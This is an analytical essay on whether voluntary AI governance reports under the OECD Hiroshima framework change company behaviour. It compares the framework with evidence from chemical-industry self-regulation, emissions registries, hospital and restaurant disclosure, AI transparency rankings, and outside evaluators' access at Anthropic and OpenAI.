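Karnofsky's most relevant evidence comes from working on a May 2025 report in which Anthropic explained to its board and the public why it believed it had met its standard. He found that collecting the information in one place made it much easier for the company to see its biggest weaknesses. Afterwards, when staff considered exempting a customer from the filters or changing how the filters worked, people often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

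It is still one insider's account of a project he helped run, though his willingness to describe the policy's failures makes it more credible. The report was also harder to write than a Hiroshima report, which only has to describe the filer's practices. Its writers had to argue that particular safeguards met a particular standard, so they needed to look for weak points in the argument.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for GovAI, lists the changes version 3.0 made besides removing the commitment to pause. The old policy was meant to specify safeguards two capability levels ahead, while the new one covers only the next level. Protection against model theft by state-level attackers is now a recommendation for the whole industry instead of a commitment Anthropic makes alone. Anthropic also dropped its commitment that, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher,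 it would make a case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Existing safeguards stay in place.

In return, Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public but not binding, and a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. An outside reviewer examines a Risk Report only in certain circumstances, so Williams and Freund conclude that the new measures still rely largely on self-reporting. By 2 April 2026 Anthropic had met two of its roadmap goals by launching a set of ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. A company controls whether it meets goals like these, so meeting them is not yet much evidence that the roadmap can force harder changes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps both the roadmap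 and the Risk Reports.

Karnofsky concludes that public goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. He thinks the target of resisting jailbreaks was both. The security expected for much more capable models was far out of reach, and he says the urgency disappeared. Published commitments changed how people worked when they were feasible, but Anthropic changed a commitment that looked too demanding. This gives partial support to both supporters and critics of voluntary reporting.

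### Chemical firms with and without a code

Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's voluntary code, is the best-studied scheme that resembles the Hiroshima framework. The industry started it in October 1989, after a disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The Chemical Manufacturers Association made the code a condition of membership.

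Members adopted more than 100 management practices but set their own pollution targets. Each year they sent the association an assessment of their own progress, signed by the chief executive. No outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it had never expelled a member for falling short when researchers first studied the scheme.

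King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) could test the code because American law already required larger plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals, whether or not they belonged to the association. The data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally release. They scored each plant by the difference between that estimate and its actual releases, which let them compare a large paint factory with a small one.

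King and Lenox found that firms that polluted more than was typical for their type of business were more likely to be members, and that members then improved more slowly than non-members. In a stricter test that controlled for lasting differences between firms, the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant. They therefore advise caution about saying that the code did harm, but are more confident that it didn't help.

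Meanwhile, toxic releases across the industry fell by nearly half. A manager at a member firm could have truthfully told an interviewer in 1996 that the company had adopted the code and become much cleaner. Only the comparison with non-members shows the problem with crediting the code for that improvement. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency.

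King and Lenox's stricter test depended on the few firms that joined or left during the period, which weakened it. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to account for self-selection differently, using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for something that would affect whether a plant's owner joined but would not otherwise affect pollution at that plant.

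In one of their examples, local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. This makes complying with the code cheaper company-wide, so Dow is more likely to join. If it does, its Louisiana plant enters the scheme for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. Comparing many such plants with similar plants outside the scheme gives an estimate of the effect of membership itself.

On this estimate, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to an equivalent plant outside the scheme. Pollution was falling by about 4 per cent a year across the sample, so joining offset more than three years of the average decline. The size of the effect is uncertain. An earlier version, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used fewer plants and found no reduction on average. It found increases of 7 to 9 per cent in air pollution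 relative to plant size, but only in some of the calculations.

The method also assumes that cleaning up one plant doesn't make it much cheaper to clean up the company's others. If Dow's engineers in Louisiana learn from a cleanup in New Jersey, the estimate will be wrong. Yet supporters of reporting hope for this kind of learning within a firm. The researchers ran statistical checks on the assumption, but it is the part of the argument most open to doubt.

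The same pair reached the opposite result on safety. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimate that members had 2.99 fewer accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3 per cent. When they matched members with similar non-members, they found a smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

One likely explanation is that an explosion injures the company's own workers and stops its production, while much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. A firm that examines itself may be more willing to fix problems that would harm the firm itself.

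### How far the chemical results apply to AI

Responsible Care is a good test of self-examination because its annual assessment was much like a Hiroshima report. A senior person vouched for the answers, and nobody outside the firm had to confirm them. The results cover the scheme before it introduced outside checks. In 2002 the industry told its critics that it had replaced the old codes and added outside verification for security. In 2005 it made independent certification compulsory for all members, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, a later study of accidents. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* reports that a federal report credited King and Lenox's research with directly helping to improve the scheme.

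If the pattern seen with accidents and pollution carries over to AI, a firm that writes a report is most likely to fix problems that would hurt the firm itself, such as leaked customer data or errors that lose contracts, and least likely to act on dangers to everybody.

There are also good reasons not to assume that the results fully apply to AI reporting. Chemical companies had decades of experience managing plants by 1989, so they may have learned little from an annual self-assessment, whereas many firms are governing AI for the first time. The association required its members to take part, which may have brought in more reluctant participants than the Hiroshima framework does. Evidence on voluntary pollution schemes in general is also divided. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cite some studies that found them quite effective and others that found them useless or worse.

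King and Lenox compare Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear plant operators run to check each other's safety. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute closely, considered it highly successful. The institute could turn to a regulator, and twice passed its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The OECD has no comparable arrangement with any regulator.

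### Reported cuts and rising emissions

Chemical companies sent their self-assessments to a trade association. The American electricity companies that joined the Department of Energy's voluntary greenhouse gas registry reported their emissions reductions to the government under a programme Congress created in 1992.

Thomas Lyon and Eun-Hee Kim could check the claims because the same companies had to give another federal agency detailed data on the fuel they burned. In an early version of the study, described in University of Michigan's *Power companies turn on the greenwash* (2007), they compared eight years of reports with the fuel data. Emissions had actually risen for 323 of the 550 reports, or 59 per cent.

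The companies mostly hadn't broken any rules. The rules let them report on the whole company or on selected projects, and measure reductions against a past year or a hypothetical one. Suppose an electricity company emits 10 million tonnes in its base year. It then upgrades one power station, which saves 200,000 tonnes, but burns more coal elsewhere to meet rising demand, which adds 700,000. Its emissions have risen to 10.5 million tonnes, yet its report on the upgrade correctly shows a reduction of 200,000.

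The published study, *Strategic environmental disclosure* (Kim and Lyon, 2011), confirms that participants as a group reported reductions while their emissions increased, and that non-participants' emissions fell. Taking part had no significant effect on changes in carbon intensity, the amount of carbon a company emits per unit of output. Why companies joined is less certain. According to the 2007 account, participants were more often in states with many members of environmental groups, but the published study finds that pressure from such groups made joining less likely.

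Like the Hiroshima framework, the registry lets developers choose what a report covers. Of the 24 reports that Bogen and colleagues read, 13 described the whole company, ten mixed company policy with particular models, and one focused on models. A developer could therefore report fully on its best-tested product and say little about the others.

The registry is weaker evidence about self-examination, though. A utility could add up the savings from one project without asking who in the company was responsible for emissions, whereas the Hiroshima questions at least cover responsibility. Kim and Lyon's method is also hard to apply to AI because it requires a second, compulsory set of figures, and there is no measure of AI safety that every developer must report in the same units.

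### The study that would settle it

The Hiroshima framework has accidentally produced a promising comparison group. About 20 of the organisations that pledged to report on version 2.0 had done so by the end of November, and 30 or so had not. Because those 30 also pledged publicly, they should resemble the filers more closely than firms that never showed interest. Fewer than half of the 17 members of the task force that helped design the first questionnaire filed in the first round, so the rest form a smaller group of the same kind.

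A researcher would decide in advance which changes count, such as giving a named person the power to stop a release, hiring outside testers for the first time, or adding staff to a safety team. At least one should be hard to fake on paper, such as holding back a release because of a test result. The researcher would then date each change using minutes, contracts and old versions of policies. A published score would not work as the measure. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, for example, rates developers on what they disclose, so a firm could raise its score by publishing more without changing its practices.

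The results might look like this, with invented averages for the number of changes per firm:

| | Year before the pledge | Year after the filing date | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 firms that pledged and filed | 2.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 30 firms that pledged and didn't file | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |

The best estimate is that filing led to 0.5 extra changes per firm. Firms that filed made 1.5 extra changes each, but firms that didn't file made one each over the same period, perhaps because of new laws or demanding customers.

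With so few firms, the gap between the groups' average increases might be luck. If the increase at individual firms typically differs from their group's average by about two changes, the gap would have to exceed roughly 1.1 changes before a researcher could confidently rule out chance. Researchers could not detect a small effect until they had several years of filings.

The researcher would also need to ask why firms didn't file. Some may have had too few staff and would probably have improved more slowly anyway, so the study would overstate the effect of reporting. Others may have started drafting, found something embarrassing and stopped. If they then fixed the problem, they benefited from drafting without filing, and the study would understate the value of writing a report. If the framework raises expectations for everyone, as Responsible Care may have done for non-members, it also affects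 the firms that didn't file, so they don't show what would have happened without it.

The OECD could avoid most of these problems in a later round by drawing lots among the firms that pledge, so that half publish their reports in the spring and the rest a year later. It could also ask some of the second group to complete the questionnaire in the spring but keep their answers private until they are due to publish. If those firms changed as much as the ones that published, the benefit would come from writing the report. If they changed no more than the firms that had not yet written anything, the benefit would come from publication.

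## Do readers compare reports, and do firms respond?

A published report can put pressure on a firm only if people compare it with other reports and the firm cares about the result. There is almost no direct evidence that this has happened with the Hiroshima reports. Researchers know much more about two rankings of AI developers, and about older schemes that made hospitals, factories and restaurants publish data on their performance.

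### Putting two Hiroshima reports side by side

The length of a report is a poor guide to how much a firm does about safety. The 24 reports filed by late November 2025 total exactly 500 pages, according to Bogen and colleagues' page counts. Microsoft wrote 60 pages and Anthropic wrote ten, one more than Data Privacy and AI, a German consultancy with fewer than ten employees. TELUS Digital wrote the second-longest report, at 43 pages, although it marked several sections as not applicable because it doesn't deploy advanced AI systems.

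The reports also differ in scope. Thirteen cover the whole company, and ten mix company policy with information about particular models. Eight filers wrote mainly as developers and six as deployers, while the rest mixed the two or did something else. A hospital group comparing how carefully two suppliers test might find that one describes its company-wide testing policy and the other describes the tests it ran on a single model. The hospital group couldn't tell whether the first supplier tested the product it wants to buy, or whether the second tests anything else.

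A third of the filers relied heavily on links to outside pages. Some used them to add detail, but others, mostly large firms with plenty of published documents, used them in place of an answer. Since a company can edit a linked page after it files, someone who opens a 2025 report in 2027 may find the 2027 policy at the link and conclude that the policy hasn't changed. Bogen and colleagues also found that filers described their safety tests but rarely gave error rates or other figures.

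Version 2.0 lets readers count how many filers follow a given practice. According to the OECD, 16 of the 26 filers that build or deploy AI agents describe how they include agents in managing risk over a system's life. A risk manager whose firm assesses only the model can now show her executives that eight organisations also look at an agent's tools and data, including a business with fewer than ten staff. Her executives can reply that most filers do the same as their firm, so these counts may reassure a firm as easily as they embarrass it.

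A tick also doesn't show whether a firm is guarding against the right danger. Readers could judge that only if companies stated which AI risks they face and which safeguards address them, as *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) recommends. The study searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. Among the developers of general-purpose AI in the sample, 85 per cent acknowledged discrimination and 15 per cent misalignment. The sample excluded Anthropic and OpenAI, which were not listed companies, so the figures don't describe the leading developers as a group. But they do show how a firm could give full answers about its safeguards while leaving out a risk that experts consider grave.

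### Who has read them?

About half of the respondents to Bogen and colleagues' survey had heard of the Hiroshima framework but didn't know it in detail. They were recruited largely through professional networks and mailing lists, so awareness among ordinary buyers of AI is probably much lower. Bogen and colleagues describe deployers and users as still largely unfamiliar with the framework. This weakens the theory that readers put pressure on firms, because deployers include the business customers who should have the most influence.

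The survey asked people who knew the framework whether other organisations' reports helped them write their own policies, and what in the reports helped them decide whom to work with. These questions come close to testing whether readers use the reports. According to the published study, organisations regard the reports as a resource for both purposes, but the study does not tally the answers or describe any case in which a report changed a purchase or a policy.

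Of all the possible readers, we can be most confident about the filers. Some of those who spoke to Ema and colleagues in spring 2025 had already looked at other companies' answers, and a few wanted a word or page limit because the long reports were hard to read. In the recorded comments, no one mentions a filer borrowing a practice from a rival.

Another clue is that most of the 17 organisations that helped design the questionnaire did not file in the first round. Some of them, such as SaferAI and LNE, a French testing laboratory, would have had little to say about AI systems of their own. But Databricks, Meta and Mistral AI also stayed out, though they sell or release models and knew about the framework from the start. They presumably thought that the drawbacks of filing outweighed the benefits, or that few people would notice if they didn't file.

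### The argument over ranking

Some participants objected strongly when Ema and colleagues showed their sample ranking to a meeting of filers, officials and academics in Tokyo. In an article on the OECD's site, the researchers explained the objections that simple rankings could distort incentives, discourage firms from taking part, and turn an exercise in openness into a performance. The researchers largely agreed. They now prefer to treat a report as earning credit for effort, and to leave audits to some other scheme.

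Objectors to ranking have a good point when the scheme is voluntary. If 30 firms file and a newspaper lists the bottom ten, those ten can avoid being listed again by not filing the next year. The other 20 file, and there is a new bottom ten. If readers don't notice who is missing, ranking punishes firms for filing. It is also hard to see what a single score would mean for organizations as different as OpenAI and the Paris metro.

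But the attendees included representatives of the companies that would be ranked. Bogen and colleagues note that companies may resist closer comparison if it would expose gaps in their practices. They also point out that a firm with strong practices gains little from filing if readers can't see that it is better than its peers, so without comparison the scheme may lose the firms that would set the best example.

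Outsiders can avoid the problem of firms dropping out by ranking all of them, whether or not they cooperate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* did this. It gave Microsoft 90 per cent for explaining how its safety framework fits into its corporate governance and for promising reviews every six months. Google DeepMind got 10 per cent because it mentioned only "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without naming any. That score did not depend on whether Google answered the Hiroshima questionnaire.

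### Three years of transparency scores

The longest series of measurements comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities. They score AI developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a developer has disclosed what it pays the workers who prepare its training data. In 2023 they searched for public information on ten developers, and the average score was 37 out of 100.

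*The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) kept the same 100 indicators as the 2023 edition but asked developers to write reports themselves. Fourteen of the 19 developers approached sent one. Two researchers independently scored each answer, and developers then spent several weeks disputing the scores by email and video call. A developer that received a zero could still earn the point by agreeing to publish the missing information. On average, each developer released previously non-public information on 16.6 indicators. The average score rose to 58, and all eight developers that had also been scored in 2023 improved.

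This is the clearest case of AI firms responding to a comparison, though some of the new information was easy to provide. For instance, several companies earned points by explaining that they used no human labour to create training data. OpenAI gained one point. Developers made very little progress on harder subjects, such as letting outsiders see their training data or publishing tests of their safeguards.

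The next edition seemed to undo most of this. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, report an average of 40.69 for 13 companies. The researchers have scored six companies in all three editions:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
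| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average of these six | 36 | 54 | 43 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

Roughly two thirds of the 17-point fall in the overall average comes from a change in which companies were scored. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI appeared for the first time in 2025, with an average of 21.5, and some of the best performers of 2024 were no longer included. The average for the nine companies scored in both years fell from about 55 to 49.

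The remaining six points are hard to interpret too. The researchers replaced 55 of the indicators, altered 36 and kept nine unchanged, and they made several stricter. In 2024, for example, a developer could earn a point for any clear description of several things its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. A company that published the same facts in both years could therefore have lost points.

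Cooperation also fell, with 30 per cent of the companies approached in 2025 agreeing to write a report, down from 74 per cent, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). When a company refused, the researchers either dropped it or searched for the information themselves. Companies that write their own reports tend to score much higher, which partly explains Mistral's fall of 37 points, the largest of all. Microsoft took part in 2024 but declined in 2025, when it filed the longest Hiroshima report. One company said this sort of transparency didn't suit firms that sell to businesses, although the three top scorers all sell to businesses too.

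Some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Other firms' scores rose, though. IBM went from 64 to 95, the highest score in the history of the index, and Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, went from 56 to 72. After seeing their draft scores, companies still clarified or corrected their information on about 19 indicators on average, which raised the final score by almost ten points.

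### Comfortable in the middle

Five of the companies scored in 2025 (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models. They ranked in the middle of the table, with scores between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have no reason to aim for a high one. If that is right, a ranking can lift the worst firms towards the average and then have no further effect.

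This is only suggestive, because large developers might have reached similar scores without thinking about rank at all. They are fighting copyright lawsuits, which makes them reluctant to describe their training data, and they treat their computing power as a commercial secret. But IBM earned every available point on training data, computing power and other inputs, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none, so firms evidently have a good deal of choice about what they disclose.

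The published scores also give some support to the idea that business customers have the most influence. The four companies that mainly sell to other businesses (AI21 Labs, Amazon, IBM and Writer) averaged 68, and the other nine averaged 29. Business customers may have demanded the information, and these four firms may also have had less to lose by giving it, but nobody has asked their customers.

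A higher score means only that a firm has told people more. The best evidence that a public comparison can change an AI product itself comes from an older case that Bommasani and colleagues describe. In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested face recognition systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, and found that they worked much better for some groups of people than for others. A year later Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested those three, along with systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first test had not covered. IBM, Microsoft and Megvii had narrowed their gaps considerably, while Amazon and Kairos had gaps about as large as the other three had started with.

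The newcomers serve as a rough comparison group, which makes it hard to attribute the improvement to general progress in the technology. But the sample is tiny, and the test differed from the Hiroshima reports in that outsiders ran it, every company faced the same task, and the result was a number that a company could improve by fixing its product.

### Grades for safety

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) attempts to grade safety practice as well as openness. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Seven outside experts read evidence on nine developers, covering 37 indicators in six areas, and graded each developer in each area. One indicator is Hiroshima reporting.

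| Developer | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F |

Of the eight developers with an earlier grade, one improved and four got worse, whereas one would expect grades to rise if firms competed for them. Meta published a more detailed safety framework, which may have been a response to a bad grade, but several of its competitors did the same because deadlines under American and European law were approaching.

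Anthropic kept first place in the same half-year in which it dropped its commitment to pause. The institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned such pledges. The second-placed firm was well behind, so Anthropic didn't need a better grade to stay ahead. A ranking rewards a firm for beating its rivals, so all the firms can lower their standards together without any of them losing its place.

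The grades also have weaknesses. The experts chose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual marks confidential. One indicator is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised, so a small part of the grade measures agreement with the institute.

Still, the institute's experts and the Stanford team reached similar conclusions. Among the eight developers in both rankings, Anthropic comes first in each, Google and OpenAI take the next two places, and Mistral and xAI are in the bottom three. So readers with enough time can compare AI developers using public documents. Nobody has yet measured whether developers then become safer.

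### Hospitals that knew their results would be public

Research on other industries has gone further because there was something to measure. Judith Hibbard, Jean Stockard and Martin Tusler ran the most useful experiment for this question, described in *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?* (2003). An employers' group in Wisconsin published a report comparing 24 hospitals on deaths and complications, including those in maternity and heart care. The researchers randomly assigned other hospitals in the state to receive either a private report on their own performance or no report.

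Comparing the three groups separates the effect of a hospital knowing its own results from the effect of other people knowing them. Public results prompted more work to improve than private ones, and the difference was clear in maternity care, where the public report had exposed weak hospitals. The employers' group chose the hospitals for the public report, so that part of the comparison wasn't random, and those hospitals may have been unusual in other ways.

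When the same researchers followed up about two years later, the hospitals in the public report had improved more in maternity care than the others. The report had not caused them to lose or gain patients. Their managers had expected it to affect their reputation, and surveys suggested that it did. This is encouraging for supporters of AI reporting, since a firm may respond even if no customer leaves. But these managers had reason to believe that local people would see a simple comparison with nearby hospitals.

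### Factories on the front page

Since the late 1980s, American law has required large plants to publish their releases of toxic chemicals in the Toxics Release Inventory. King and Lenox used these figures to test the chemical industry's voluntary code. When the government released the first figures in 1989, newspapers and environmental groups used them to list the worst polluters.

James Hamilton reports in *Pollution as News* (1995) that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the data was released. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen report in *Information as Regulation* (1997) that the firms whose shares fell the most later cut their emissions by more than other firms in their industries.

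These studies trace the whole path from publication to readers to firms' conduct, which is rare. They can't show how much of the national fall in toxic releases was due to publication. Every large plant had to report, so there was no similar group of plants that didn't. Firms that start with very high emissions also have the most easy cuts to make, and new pollution laws took effect in the same years. The market may have reacted so sharply because the figures were new, and a company's third or fourth annual report would be less surprising.

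### Restaurant grades, checked again

Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie's study of hygiene grades in Los Angeles, *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), is probably the most famous evidence in favour of disclosure. They estimated that restaurants' revenue rose by 5.7 per cent with an A in the window and fell by 1 per cent with a C. Inspection scores rose, hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20 per cent compared with the rest of California, and Jin and Leslie concluded that restaurants had become cleaner.

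In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader reanalyzed the hospital figures with more years and better data. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before the grades were introduced, so illness was unusually high in the "before" period and would have fallen without the grades.

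To check, they applied the original method to other counties in Southern California, where restaurant grading hadn't changed. They found the same effect there, so something other than grading was responsible for it.

Their reanalysis dealt with illness, so the evidence that diners noticed the grades still stands, but we lack evidence that the grades made anyone healthier. Similarly, a study could show that customers read AI safety reports, that they prefer firms with good ones, and that firms' scores go up, yet the number of accidents might not fall.

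### Learning where you stand

Sorabh Tomar's *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (2023) is the closest match to the hope that firms will learn from each other's reports. From 2010 the American government required large industrial sites to measure and report their greenhouse gas emissions, but it didn't publish the first figures until 2012. In between, managers knew their own emissions but couldn't see anyone else's.

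Measuring emissions produced no noticeable cut on its own, but emissions at the sites fell by 7.9 per cent after the measurements were published. Tomar attributes the fall to benchmarking: a manager who sees that a similar plant emits a fifth less knows that a reduction is possible, and can expect regulators and head office to know it too. Worry about future climate laws seems to have been part of the motive.

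Saeri and colleagues cite research with a similar result from Britain, where the government required listed companies to include emissions figures in the annual report. Measured against comparable firms elsewhere in Europe, the British companies' emissions fell by roughly 8 per cent. Both figures come from compulsory schemes, whereas Kim and Lyon found that the American electricity companies that reported voluntarily in the 1990s increased their emissions.

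### When disclosure worked

The successful schemes had several features in common that had little to do with how much firms wrote.

| Scheme | What readers could compare | Who chose the measure | Could a weak performer stay out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin hospital report | Deaths and complications | An employers' group | No |
| Toxics Release Inventory | Pounds of each chemical released | The government | Only if it was below the size limits |
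| Los Angeles restaurant grades | A letter from A to C | County inspectors | Not in most of the county |
| American greenhouse gas reports | Tonnes of gas | The government | Only if it emitted too little to count |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Points out of 100 | University researchers | Not always, since they scored some that refused |
| Hiroshima reports | Ticks and descriptions | Largely the firm, which picks what to describe | Yes |

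The most obvious of these features is a common figure, which lets a manager quickly see that a rival is doing better and lets a journalist print a list. Someone other than the firm chose the figure, and firms couldn't avoid comparison by staying silent. The audience could be quite small. A few investors were enough in the toxic chemicals case, and the Wisconsin hospitals responded even though they hadn't lost patients.

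Firms also improved in the areas people measured. Makers of face recognition systems reduced their error rates because testers had published them. AI developers have raised their transparency scores by being more transparent. A register of governance reports is unlikely to produce much beyond better governance reports, unless the OECD asks for something closer to the outcome it wants.

Bogen and colleagues recommended adding quantitative measures, and filters that would let readers pick out similar organisations. Filers could start with a few numbers, such as how many releases they delayed in the past year because of a test result, or the typical number of days between learning of a serious flaw and fixing it. A manager could compare these numbers with a competitor's, but they would need careful definitions, because a firm that tests more will find more flaws and may look worse.

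Numbers of this kind suit frequent and visible failures, such as wrong doses or leaked data, much better than they suit the worst dangers. Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory after the Bhopal disaster and required plants to publish how much they released each year. Readers could use the inventory to find out which factory released the most, but not which was most likely to have an accident that killed thousands of people.

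## Are the reports true, and are candid firms penalised?

A manager can learn from a competitor's figures only if they are true, but the OECD checks only that the filer is eligible, the answers are complete and the links work. Tarn Health's report would have passed these checks even if the coordinator had pasted in the outdated 2023 policy.

The firm's attestation adds little protection, because it covers only what the firm knows. Tarn's coordinator knew that the policy was out of date because she had asked five departments. A coordinator who had asked only the legal team could have attested to the policy in good faith, so the rule is hardest on firms that have examined themselves.

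The OECD could check a sample of claims by using its power to request non-public information. For example, it could pick three claims at random from each report and ask for proof, such as the minutes of a meeting at which somebody delayed a release. For the 35 reports of 2026, that would mean 105 requests. The OECD would have to drop its rule that staff don't verify the substance of reports, and some firms might stop filing.

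Checking many of the claims would reveal little because they are vague. Bogen and colleagues partly blame the questions for the vagueness of the first reports, since many asked whether a firm did something without asking exactly what it did. Companies tended to write that they had policies on privacy, but gave little detail on matters such as masking personal information in training data. An auditor could quickly confirm that such a policy exists, but would learn almost nothing about what the company does.

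Bogen and colleagues want firms to say which parts of a report an outsider has audited, who did the audit, when, and what they found. Asking for this would cost the OECD very little, and a sceptical reader could write to the auditor to check.

### Promises to the White House

A study of the promises that AI companies made to the White House shows how much outsiders can establish from public documents. Fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taken word for word from the original text. They searched for what the 16 companies had published by 31 December 2024, excluding leaks and press reports. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

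The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copied them could run the model without the developer's safeguards.

But the researchers gave a zero whenever they couldn't find enough public evidence, so a company with excellent security that had never described it would score the same as one with no security. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, so a silent company hadn't necessarily broken its word. Some of the companies that promised to protect model weights hardly develop models, and a detailed account of a firm's defences could help thieves. Still, for each security indicator, at least one company earned a point, so the others could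 probably have published something without much danger.

A high score can mislead as well. The average for marking AI-made images and audio was 92 per cent, partly because companies that produced neither got the points automatically. Companies also got credit for steps that fitted a commitment even if they did other things that worked against it. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting abuse material there.

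The 53 per cent therefore measures how much evidence outsiders could find. Companies may have kept more of their promises, or fewer. The scores are also a weak guide to later conduct. OpenAI, which scored highest, went on to have the most notorious incidents of 2026.

### Letting assessors in

Two developers have since given outsiders access to non-public information. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to account publicly for its decisions but can't publish everything relevant, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. The assessors see the evidence instead and publish their conclusions.

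According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, the six METR staff have company hardware, office space and tools broadly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can make limited redactions. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may say what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether the removal was justified. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosafety non-profit, does narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them.

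OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November, on tighter terms. The table compares these with the two sets of terms METR has had at Anthropic.

| Assessor | What it can see | What the company can keep out of print |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Roughly what the company's own risk assessors see | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture |
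| METR at Anthropic, under an earlier agreement | Internal data, test scores of unreleased models and interviews with researchers | Any non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and records, for four months | Confidential information, and staff remarks that OpenAI won't confirm and Apollo can't establish independently |
| METR at OpenAI | Records of OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward | Confidential information |
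| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models and OpenAI's own alignment tests, for six weeks | Confidential information, and results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Confidential information. OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

The rule about staff remarks matters a good deal for checking governance reports. Suppose a firm reports that its safety lead can stop a release, and an engineer tells an assessor that the sales team once overruled her. Under the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo could publish the remark only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo found independent proof. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right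 to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

Apollo's staff also have to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an unapproved employee who approaches them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in the same article that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

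Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside investigators, wrote that the company was quietly retreating from that promise. OpenAI had recently fired him and two other safety employees, so he has a grievance as well as inside knowledge. The published terms support his main point, since they give much less access than METR's staff have at Anthropic.

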